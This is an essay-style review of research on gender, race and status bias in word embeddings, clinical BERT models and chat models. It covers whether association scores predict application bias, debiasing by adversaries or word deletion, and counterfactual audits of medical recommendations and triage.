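### Do the scores predict what a system does?

Even perfect removal would matter only if associations in the embedding affect the systems built on it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming this effect. "Intrinsic" metrics such as WEAT measure only the embedding, while "extrinsic" ones measure gaps between groups in a finished system.

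They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then weakened or strengthened the stereotypes in them by rebalancing the training text or adjusting the trained vectors. For each version, they computed the WEAT effect size, trained a system on the embedding, and measured the system's gaps in precision and recall. Some systems identified whom a pronoun refers to in English text, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. If WEAT predicted bias, the gaps should have risen and fallen with the effect size across the hundreds of systems.

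Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between association test scores and bias in applications. The pronoun task came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when they moved the vectors and negative when they rebalanced the text. The unmodified embeddings also gave conflicting results. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower. They advised developers to test applications directly.

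Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of metric had often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT list concerns maths and the arts, while the pronoun task concerns stereotypes about jobs. When they repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from each task's data, they found moderate to high correlations with some extrinsic metrics, but little or none with the others.

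*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) had already shown that this matching can determine whether a correlation appears. An earlier study had used the same dataset to measure bias in applications and a different intrinsic metric, one designed for language models, and found a strong correlation between the two. When *Choose Your Lenses* measured the intrinsic metric on another dataset, the correlation vanished ($r^2$ = 0.025).

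The objection is fair, but it does not help a developer much. An embedding score seems to predict bias only when the words used to compute it come from the task, and not always then. A developer who has the task's data can instead train the system and measure the gaps between groups directly.

These experiments mostly concern older models, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed, as *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes in its literature review. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the negative results to using different metrics for the two kinds of bias. Using the same metrics for both, it found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to tasks set in a prompt.

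*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the most recent test, which prompts eight current chat models for their associations instead of measuring vectors. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. Given only a surname, each model divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different prestige. The models also scored invented applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

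Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But in five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, an elite surname changed the applicant's score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

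Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, and most effects on decisions were close to zero, which left little for any measure to predict. The individual cases are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but treated the applicants almost identically, so an auditor who tested only for associations would have flagged the wrong model.

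## A BERT model trained on hospital notes

The difference between a model's associations and its behavior also matters in medicine, where an error can mean a missed diagnosis. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly a BERT model trained on hospital notes associated medical conditions with men or women, and then how well classifiers built on it worked for different groups of patients.

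The researchers started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and continued its fill-in-the-blank training on MIMIC-III. This database holds about two million notes on patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

Even before this training, SciBERT's output could differ by a patient's race. Zhang and colleagues gave it a sentence, adapted from a real note, about a patient who became "belligerent and violent", and had it fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black patient. Changing the patient's race in a single sentence can't show how common such differences are.

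### The log probability bias score

To measure associations more systematically, Zhang and colleagues used the log probability bias score. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, had proposed it because WEAT gave inconsistent results on models like BERT. For a sentence such as "this is a 45-year-old man with a history of diabetes", it works as follows:

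1. Blank out "man" and record the probability that the model gives to "man" in that position. This is $p_{\text{target}}$.
2. Blank out "diabetes" as well and record the probability of "man" again. This is $p_{\text{prior}}$.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

4. Do the same for "woman" and compare the two scores.

In an invented example, mentioning diabetes in a sentence raises the probability of "man" from 0.50 to 0.60, so its score is ln(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.18. The probability of "woman" falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so its score is ln(0.30 / 0.40) = −0.29. The difference of 0.47 means that mentioning diabetes shifts the prediction towards men.

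The score includes the prior because a model may give "man" a high probability in most sentences of this kind, whatever the condition. If "man" had a probability of 0.60 whether or not the sentence mentioned diabetes, its score would be zero. The scores for men and women can both be positive or both negative, because some of the probability goes to other words that could fill the blank, such as "patient".

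Kurita and colleagues used WEAT and their own score to test BERT for five associations, including flowers with pleasant words. None was significant at the 1% level with WEAT, while all five were with the new score. But dividing by the prior may not remove every general preference for male words. BERT associated 80% of the listed positive character traits and 79% of the negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she".

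### Associations before and after clinical training

Zhang and colleagues wrote between 256 and 18,000 sentences for each of eight medical topics, allowing for the different shorthand clinicians use. The table shows the average scores, with an asterisk where the difference between male and female words was significant at the 1% level. The last column shows the share of men among patients whose discharge notes mention the topic.

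| Topic | SciBERT: male / female | After clinical training: male / female | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.129 / 0.317 | 0.616 / −1.247* | 64.6% |
| Heart disease | 0.204 / 0.333* | 0.264 / −0.352* | 58.7% |
| Addiction | 0.202 / 0.313 | 0.021 / −0.515* | 57.4% |
| Painkillers | 1.295 / 2.127 | −0.077 / 0.105 | 56.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.100 / 0.251 | 0.205 / −0.865* | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | 0.413 / 0.437 | 0.440 / −0.402* | 55.8% |
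| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.070 / 0.032 | −0.636 / −1.357* | 51.9% |
| Mental illness | −0.414 / −0.164* | 0.084 / −0.263* | 48.4% |

Before clinical training, SciBERT showed a significant gender difference on two of the eight topics, both favouring female words. After clinical training, the model showed a significant difference on seven topics, all favouring male words. Mentioning HIV then typically made male words about 1.9 times as probable and female words only 0.3 times as probable as they were without the mention.

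Some of this increase may be due to vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point out that their sentences use terms much more common in hospital notes than in scientific papers, so SciBERT may not have learned what "htn" (hypertension) meant. Many of the sentences are also close variants of each other, and with thousands of them even a small difference can be statistically significant. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the number of significant topics.

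### Which associations do the patients justify?

Even a large difference may be justified. Nearly two thirds of the patients with HIV in the hospital's notes were men, so a model that gives male words a higher probability in a sentence about HIV reflects a real pattern among those patients.

Hypertension is the telling case because men and women have it at roughly equal rates, according to a US survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. They point out that hypertension nevertheless comes up in the notes of more men than women, and suggest that the model learned an unwanted association from this imbalance.

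However, the notes hardly contain such an association. Men made up 56% of the patients in the largest group of prediction tasks, so a share of 55.8% among patients with hypertension is what one would expect if the condition had nothing to do with gender. The billing codes even point slightly the other way, with hypertension in 42.4% of women and 40.0% of men. (The paper's appendix prints these two figures in reverse, but the overall rate of 41.1% only adds up if the columns are swapped.)

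By a rough calculation, the model's scores differed more between men and women than the patient numbers would predict. There were 1.82 men for every woman among the HIV patients, compared with 1.28 among patients in general. If the model matched these figures, its scores for men and women would differ by ln(1.82 / 1.28) = 0.35. The actual difference was 1.86. For hypertension, the expected difference was about zero and the actual one was 0.84. The calculation is rough because BERT learns from sentences rather than patients, and men's notes might mention a condition more often.

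Mental illness also leaned male after the training, although slightly more than half of those patients were women. Still, HIV had the highest share of men and the largest difference, while mental illness had the lowest share and the smallest significant difference. The scores seem to combine real differences between the topics with a general shift towards male words in sentences about illness.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) found a similar mismatch for race and gender in ClinicalBERT, another model trained on MIMIC-III. The audit used 98 sentences from the notes and eight combinations of race and gender. Of 32 significant associations, 21 contradicted the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes,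 but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

Soetan concludes that the model generates most of its bias itself instead of inheriting it from the data. The evidence for this broad claim is weak. The frequencies count a word anywhere in a group's notes, while the model reacts to an explicit phrase such as "Black patient", which may be rare in real notes. Soetan acknowledges both problems. Some of the contradictions also depend on tiny differences. "Agitated", for example, appears 4.6 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 4.4 times for white patients. Still, the audit is another reason not to treat a model's associations as a summary of its training data.

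For most conditions, nobody can check an association against the true rates either. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared the associations language models make between diseases and US groups with how common the diseases are in those groups, but found usable official statistics for only 15 of 89 diseases. For those 15, the models' associations differed substantially from the real rates.

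### Gaps in 57 prediction tasks

The second test in *Hurtful Words* compares errors instead of associations. One task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using notes from the first 48 hours. Another 28 tasks use all of a patient's notes to predict 25 specific diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and three broad ones, such as any chronic disease. The remaining 28 tasks make the same 28 predictions from only the first note.

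For each task, Zhang and colleagues kept the clinical model's parameters fixed and trained a small neural network on the patient's age, three illness severity scores, and the clinical model's embeddings of the notes. They then counted the tasks with a significant gap between groups in recall, positive rate or specificity. They prioritized recall because a missed diagnosis is usually worse than a false alarm.

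The numbers in brackets in the table are the counts after correcting for multiple testing, because about three of 57 tests would be significant by chance.

| Group | Recall gaps | Recall gaps in the group's favour, before correction | Positive-rate gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (6) | 8 | 25 (23) | 20 (16) |
| English speakers | 7 (1) | 2 | 17 (14) | 9 (3) |
| White | 4 (0) | 3 | 22 (17) | 12 (9) |
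| Black | 5 (2) | 1 | 18 (14) | 11 (9) |
| Hispanic | 7 (7) | 0 | 18 (15) | 20 (16) |
| Asian | 8 (6) | 5 | 7 (1) | 8 (6) |
| Other ethnicity | 10 (10) | 0 | 8 (2) | 9 (5) |
| Medicare | 33 (35) | 28 | 51 (51) | 48 (48) |
| Private insurance | 15 (12) | 1 | 41 (41) | 40 (44) |
| Medicaid | 20 (19) | 4 | 31 (32) | 30 (30) |

The ethnicity and insurance rows compare each group with the group that differs from it most, which makes gaps easier to find. A few insurance counts are higher after the correction. A correction can't add significant results, so the two sets of counts must come from slightly different calculations.

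The evidence on gender is weaker once corrected. Recall was better for men in eight of the 13 tasks with a significant gap, but only six of those 13 gaps remained significant after the correction. It's unclear which sex had better recall in those six tasks, because the corrected figures on direction conflict with the original ones.

The results for Hispanic patients are more consistent. All seven recall gaps remained significant, and all were to these patients' disadvantage. Every significant specificity gap was in their favour. The classifiers predicted disease less often in Hispanic patients, so they missed more diagnoses and raised fewer false alarms.

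The opposite happened with Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The classifiers detected more of these patients' conditions but also raised more false alarms. Older people have more illnesses, and the classifiers received each patient's age as input, so age rather than insurance may explain much of this gap.

Zhang and colleagues offer medical explanations for some of the other gaps. For example, women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which makes any single one harder to predict. The diagnoses came from hospital billing records, which can contain errors and biases. If doctors missed a condition more often in one group, a classifier that also missed it would be scored as correct. Zhang and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate real medical differences from unwanted bias.

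### From the association to the gap

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on the same model but did not connect the results. Hypertension, diabetes and heart disease appear in both tests, yet they do not report whether the conditions with stronger gender associations had larger gaps. They also do not report how the original SciBERT performed on the 57 tasks. Those results would have shown whether the gaps grew along with the associations.

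The fill-in-the-blank test shows that mentioning a condition changes BERT's prediction of a patient's gender, whereas a diagnostic classifier predicts the condition from information about the patient. In the records themselves, the association is equally strong in both directions. If patients with HIV are 1.15 times as likely to be men as patients in general, then men are 1.15 times as likely as patients in general to have HIV. But a diagnostic classifier doesn't reuse BERT's gender predictions. It learns from labelled patients and can learn to rely on symptoms and test results. The association is therefore only a possible cause of a gap in error rates. The gaps were found by comparing error rates directly, without the association test.

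Studies that compared the two kinds of measure found a weak connection or none. Kurita and colleagues tested a BERT-based system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The system was more likely to leave a female pronoun unmatched when BERT associated the topic of the text with men, but the correlation was only 0.21.

*CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, made the comparison for 13 Mistral and Llama models, four of them adapted to medicine. It measured sex associations by comparing the probabilities of male and female names after the name of a disease. It also took 199 hospital records of white men, changed the patient's sex to female, and recorded the change in each model's recall. Llama 2 Chat 13B had the strongest associations (0.53, where zero means none), but its recall fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B had some of the weakest (0.14),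 and its recall fell by 2.7 points. None of the changes in recall was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, though it agrees with the results on Chilean surnames.

Developers of medical systems still rarely compare groups directly. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers from 2019 to 2024, found that only five mentioned fairness between groups in discussing model development.

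### Training a model to hide gender

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair their model with adversarial debiasing, which trains BERT against a second network, called the adversary. The adversary is trained to predict the patient's gender from the embedding that BERT produces for a passage. BERT is trained to make those predictions less accurate while continuing with its usual tasks.

Let $L_{\text{BERT}}$ be BERT's error on its usual tasks and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's error in guessing gender. The training changes BERT's parameters so as to reduce

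$$L_{\text{BERT}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

Because of the minus sign, BERT's loss falls when the adversary makes more mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets how much those mistakes count. Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$. If the method worked perfectly, the embedding would contain no information about gender, and a classifier that used only the embedding could not treat men and women differently.

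The classifiers built on the debiased model were about as accurate as before. The number of tasks with a significant gender gap in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a significant gap in the rate of positive predictions stayed at 25, and the number for specificity stayed at 20. Even the improvement in recall may be small, since a gap that shrinks slightly can stop being significant. A version that hid the patient's language instead of gender left the number of significant recall gaps at 7 and raised the number of gaps in positive predictions from 17 to 20.

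The gender information also remained. The adversary failed to detect gender during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings could still tell men from women. Its AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman correctly, and guessing would give 0.50. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary was too small for a model as large as BERT. Gonen and Goldberg had found the same problem of leftover gender information in fixed word embeddings. Because so much of this information remained in BERT, the experiment can't show whether removing all of it would have closed the gaps.

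Zhang and colleagues also doubt that hiding gender is the right goal. If the embedding is independent of gender, the predictions made from it are too, so men and women must receive positive predictions equally often. That is wrong when a disease is more common in one sex. In their data, about 38% of men and 26% of women had coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. Among 100 men and 100 women, a perfect classifier would flag 38 men and 26 women. If it had to flag 32 of each, it would miss at least six men with the disease and wrongly flag at least six women.

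They suggest using an adversary later, while training the diagnostic classifier. At that stage the developer has the correct diagnoses and can aim for a different standard, such as equal recall.

### Later work on medical models

*Hurtful Words* suggests that training on medical text strengthens a model's associations. Later results are mixed. In *CLIMB*, two of the four medical models had stronger associations with sex and ethnicity than the general models they came from, and the other two had weaker ones. *CLINIC* (2025) had models fill in the blanks of clinical sentences in several languages, and the medical models gave more stereotyped answers than the others. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on healthcare text with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models prescribed opioids too often to some ethnic groups and too rarely to elderly patients,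 a different pattern from the web-trained models.

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, tried to reduce bias while keeping gender information in the model. Clinical trials long enrolled too few women, but women's share has since grown. The researchers therefore trained a small BERT model on clinical trial abstracts alongside an adversary, a second model that predicts whether an abstract dates from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. BERT learns to make its embeddings of older abstracts resemble those of newer ones. The adversary would also fail if every abstract had the same embedding, so the training loss includes a term that keeps the embeddings close to those of an ordinary model.

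They compared this model, TeDi-BERT, with a second model trained on the same kind of abstracts in the usual way, and with a version of that second model from which they had removed gender. The removal method finds a direction that reveals the gender association of words, deletes it, and repeats this 35 times. Afterwards, a linear classifier could no longer identify the gender association of disease and drug names.

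Removing gender made the model's predictions about MIMIC-III patients worse on both tasks. When predicting how long patients would stay in hospital, the model did worse than a BERT with no medical training. Agmon and colleagues take this as evidence that gender is valuable clinical information, and they too reject equal positive rates as a goal in medicine. However, they note that deleting so many directions may have damaged other information, so the loss of gender information may not be the only reason for the drop.

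TeDi-BERT did better than the ordinary model for both sexes:

| Task | Women: before, after | Men: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care or death within 30 days (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| Length of stay (average error in days, lower is better) | 4.62, 4.56 | 4.60, 4.54 |

Predictions improved by the same amount for women and men, so the gap between the sexes stayed at 0.02 on both tasks. Agmon and colleagues describe the result as progress against bias.

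## Removing or changing the patient's gender and ethnicity in clinical text

Attempts to reduce bias in hospital-trained BERT models changed the models' embeddings, which doctors can't read. Other researchers edit the clinical text instead. Some delete words that reveal a patient's gender or ethnicity before giving the note to a model. Others use counterfactual swaps, changing the patient's gender or ethnicity in the note to test whether it affects the model's answer. Clinicians can read these edits and judge whether they matter medically.

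### How notes about different patients differ

In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) counted words in 1.85 million notes from MIMIC-III, the intensive care database also used in *Hurtful Words*. The program LIWC matched the words against fixed lists, such as words for negative emotions or body parts. Markowitz then compared groups of patients, controlling for diagnosis, the note's author, and repeated notes about the same patient.

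The gender differences were statistically significant but tiny. Negative emotion words made up 1.41% of the words in women's notes and 1.39% in men's, while words for the body made up 1.86% in women's and 1.90% in men's. The average note has 271 words, so women's notes contain about one more negative emotion word than men's for every 18 notes. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in any measure.

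Ethnic differences in the use of single words were larger. The word "pain" appeared in 22.7% of notes about white patients, 19.8% of those about Black patients and 14.7% of those about Asian patients. These are raw percentages, so differences in illness or type of note could explain part of the gap.

Markowitz interprets the differences as bias in what physicians pay attention to, but some of the word lists fit medical notes badly. For example, the list meant to capture effort in "working through" a problem includes "lead", which in a heart tracing means an electrode or the signal recorded from it. In one quoted note about a Black woman, three of the eight words counted as mental effort are "lead". Even so, a model trained on the notes can use a difference in wording whatever its cause.

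### Deleting the words that reveal gender

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, wanted to find the revealing words without having to guess them. They ranked all words by how common they are in notes about women, and again for notes about men. If a word has rank $r_f$ in the first list and $r_m$ in the second, its contribution to the difference between the lists is proportional to

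$$\left|\frac{1}{r_f^{1/3}} - \frac{1}{r_m^{1/3}}\right|^{3/4}$$

If a word ranks 20th in women's notes and 2,000th in men's, the formula gives it a score of 0.39. A rarer word that ranks 5,000th and 500,000th has the same hundredfold difference in rank but scores only 0.10. The highest scores therefore go to words that are common in at least one group.

In MIMIC-III, the words most informative about a patient's gender included pronouns, "husband", "wife" and "hysterectomy", along with less obvious words such as the prostate drug Flomax (11th) and "hypothyroidism" (12th). Minot and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on how close each word's BERT embedding is to a set of gendered words, which placed Flomax 10,891st and "hypothyroidism" 17,831st. "Grandmother" ranked 4th by embedding but only 3,571st in the notes, where it is a weak sign of the patient's own gender. The comparison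 used general-purpose BERT, which exaggerates the mismatch for medical terms. Still, someone who used the embeddings to choose which words to delete would have missed some of the most informative ones.

The researchers then deleted words from the top of the list down and trained classifiers on the remaining text. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. On the full notes, BERT and Clinical BERT scored above 0.9 at predicting gender. Deleting the top 268 words, which account for 10% of the total difference between the lists, cut this to about 0.2. The score reached zero only when the deleted words accounted for nearly 80% of the difference, and by then many notes had become much shorter.

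Diagnosis scores fell much less. Clinical BERT's scores for the ten most common conditions ranged from 0.23 to 0.67 on the full notes. For six of the ten, they barely fell until about 80% of the difference had been removed. At the heaviest level of deletion reported, most scores lost 5% to 40% of their original value. The score for urinary tract infection, which had started at only 0.23, fell to zero. Women made up 61% of the patients with that diagnosis, and Minot and colleagues suspect that anatomical differences in how the infection presents played a part. If so, the deletion removed useful medical evidence along with the clues to gender.

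A simpler experiment shows that a classifier's failure to predict gender can be misleading. The researchers deleted 20 hand-picked words, such as common pronouns, from a separate set of about 1,300 clinical documents and varied how long they trained the gender classifier.

| Notes and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes, one pass through the data | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 words deleted, one pass | −0.06 | 0.00 |
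| 20 words deleted, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

With more training, the classifiers learned to predict gender from other clues in the notes, so an auditor who stopped after one pass would have wrongly concluded that the notes no longer revealed it. The score of 0.2 on MIMIC-III may also understate what a classifier trained for longer could detect.

Minot and colleagues measured how much the notes reveal about gender, and they do not claim to have removed all bias. Their results don't show that a classifier trained on the shortened notes misses diagnoses equally often in men and women.

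### Race in notes that never mention it

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nursing notes reveal a patient's race after the explicit mentions are gone. The researchers used notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center in New York, who had all described themselves as Black or white. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes, they also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that pointed to race.

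The best model still distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73.

Some of the predictive words, such as "sickle" and "asthma" for Black patients, reflect who gets which disease. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although Adam and colleagues know of no medical reason why these symptoms should be rarer in Black patients. They suspect that nurses may be overlooking skin damage on darker skin. "Husband" also pointed to white patients. Even among married women, it appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients.

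The skin words are a good argument for reading a model's weights, because they point to a possible fault in care that nobody would have found by comparing the model's accuracy across groups. But the weights can't establish that nurses missed anything, and checking that would require examining patients.

Deleting words works poorly against proxies because many weak clues add up. Suppose a note contains ten words that are each 1.2 times as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients. If the words occur independently, they multiply the odds that the patient is Black by $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$. Deleting any two still leaves a factor of $1.2^{8} \approx 4.3$. The clues in real notes overlap in what they reveal, but there are far more than ten of them. Many, like "asthma", are also medical facts that a diagnostic model needs.

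The clues help a model predict the decisions it is trained on whenever those decisions were biased. Adam and colleagues simulated this with real notes about 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults. They randomly assigned an invented condition to half the patients, then assigned its treatment to white patients more often. A simple classifier learned to recommend the treatment from the condition and notes that did not mention race. A treatment gap of 10 percentage points in the training data led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. Because the treatment bias was artificial, the experiment shows that proxies can pass on bias, but not how often they do so in hospitals.

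Adam and colleagues showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. In about three quarters of cases, the physicians said their answer was a complete guess. The researchers conclude that doctors could not catch a model that infers race, even with a perfect explanation, because they would not recognise the highlighted words as clues to race.

The comparison between doctors and models is weaker than it looks, because the model also did no better than chance on the ten notes. It had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about the other two. The point about explanations still holds, since a doctor who sees "husband" highlighted has little reason to think of race.

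### Changing the patient in difficult cases

With counterfactual swaps, the tester decides what changes, so there is no need to find every revealing word. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) applied them to difficult cases that the medical journal JAMA publishes as challenges for doctors. Each case has a description of about 250 words, a question with four possible answers, and an expert discussion. The researchers wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions and added up to five ethnicities: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. They left out cases about pregnancy and women's health, where a swap would make no sense.

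Together, the experiments tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, and scored the chosen answers separately from the written explanations. They also used SHAP to find which words in a case were associated with a correct answer. The SHAP results don't describe the model's internal computation, but they can be compared directly with accuracy. The table covers 72 cases, each in three gender versions per ethnicity, and its accuracy figures are averages over those versions.

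| Model | Accuracy, white patients | Accuracy, Black patients | SHAP score of "white" | SHAP score of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.1% | 50.0% | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 67.1% | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.3% | 70.4% | −0.32 | −0.60 |

In each model, the word with the higher SHAP score belongs to the group with the higher accuracy, which the accuracy figures already showed. The size of the scores is a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo both have a gap of 0.9 percentage points, or two answers out of 216, but the SHAP scores differ by 0.80 in GPT-3.5 and 0.28 in GPT-4 Turbo. Seen alone, the score of −0.60 for "black" in GPT-4 Turbo would suggest a much larger gap.

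Benkirane and colleagues also report that adding ethnicity changed the gender gaps. GPT-3.5 did equally well on male and neutral versions in the first experiment, but 3.8 points better on male versions once the cases specified ethnicity. Different cases could explain the change, because the first experiment used 200 from oncology, psychiatry and surgery, while the second used 72 from oncology and paediatrics.

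For the written explanations, the researchers computed embeddings with a separate model and used a gender direction like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, this time derived from 100 pairs of sentences. One of their measures adds up each word's similarity to the direction $\vec g$, weighted by the word's importance $I_w$:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \sum_w I_w \cos(\vec e_w, \vec g)$$

Adding an instruction to avoid bias did not change GPT-3.5's accuracy on Arab patients, but it moved the gender score of the model's explanations by 0.51 in the feminine direction. Positive scores lean feminine and negative scores lean masculine. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that a model can reach correct answers through biased reasoning.

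That claim is stronger than the measure supports. "He is sick" scores −0.14 and "she is sick" scores 0.22, although neither sentence contains a stereotype, so the score partly depends on the pronoun. The explanations may also be unfaithful. The result does show that explanations can change while answers stay the same.

### Repairs that moved the bias

The same study tested two ways to reduce the bias. The first was to tell the model in the prompt to avoid bias, with or without asking it to reason step by step. The effects varied by model. For GPT-4 Turbo, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on male patients and 3.9 on female patients. Compared with the original prompt, the instruction with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 points on male patients and lowered it by 0.5 on female patients.

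As a second repair, Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, or trained it further, on 1,409 questions with a balanced mix of genders and ethnicities. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the model's accuracy was for each kind of patient than on versions of the questions that did not state the gender or ethnicity.

| Patient | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
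|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Male | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

The gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 to 1.0 points, while the gap between the best and worst ethnic groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9. Black patients went from the highest accuracy of the five groups to the lowest. SkewSize, which measures how lopsided the differences are across the possible answers and is ideally zero, went from −0.25 to −0.02 for gender and from −0.49 to 0.60 for ethnicity.

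The improvement on gender is doubtful, although a developer who checked only gender would have called this a success. Accuracy was now lower for both men and women than for patients of unstated gender, and the gap for men had widened. The test set also came from only 96 original cases in cardiology and neurology, so changes of a point or two may be chance.

Fine-tuning a second model to write explanations reduced the median BiasScore for female patients from 3.02 to 0.13, but it also shifted the explanations towards masculine language for every ethnicity, most of all for Black and Hispanic patients. No clinicians took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether any of these shifts in wording would matter to a patient.

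### Larger tests on newer models

Later studies dropped the explanation measures and compared recommendations on a much larger scale. The largest, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), collected 3.4 million responses from ten models to 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them involving cancer. Each case had 34 versions that described different kinds of patient. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, but also rated these patients as more likely to become addicted. Patients described as poor or unemployed got higher risk scores and fewer opioids.

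A related study by Omar's group gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others, with the same clinical details. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found that its answers varied with the patient's description at least as much as GPT-4o's did.

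Race and sex alone may matter less in pain treatment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. They either stated the patient's race and sex or hinted at them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Across configurations, the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

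These results don't flatly contradict the larger study. Young and Matthews used only 56 cases and did not test labels such as homelessness. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise, but in their first experiment they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients, the opposite of the disparity in human care.

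They also stress that models change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, citing work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on the model. This makes some swap results hard to interpret. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit using dental X-rays, adding demographic details changed the treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without knowing how often each model changes its plan when the prompt stays the same, we can't tell how much of this is due to the patient's description.

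The evidence of bias is clearer in emergency triage. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 cases based on real hospital visits, then swapped the patient's gender and first name. The swap changed 9.9% of GPT-4.1 Nano's ratings and 43.8% of Nemotron 3 Super's. Nemotron's changes went in both directions about equally often, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet DeepSeek's ratings matched later hospital admissions almost equally well for both sexes, so comparing the sexes on that measure would have missed the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the ratings less stable in four of the five models.

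Removing name, age and gender from the prompt cut how often Gemini 3 Flash's ratings differed between the two versions of a case from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it rated an identical case twice (0.4%). Agreement with human triage fell only slightly. The method looks far more successful here than in the work on hospital notes, but this test is much easier to pass because the two versions are almost the same text once the name and gender are removed. A swap test also cannot detect the effect of any proxies in the rest of the record, since they are the same in both versions.

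## Word-level explanations of hate speech classifiers
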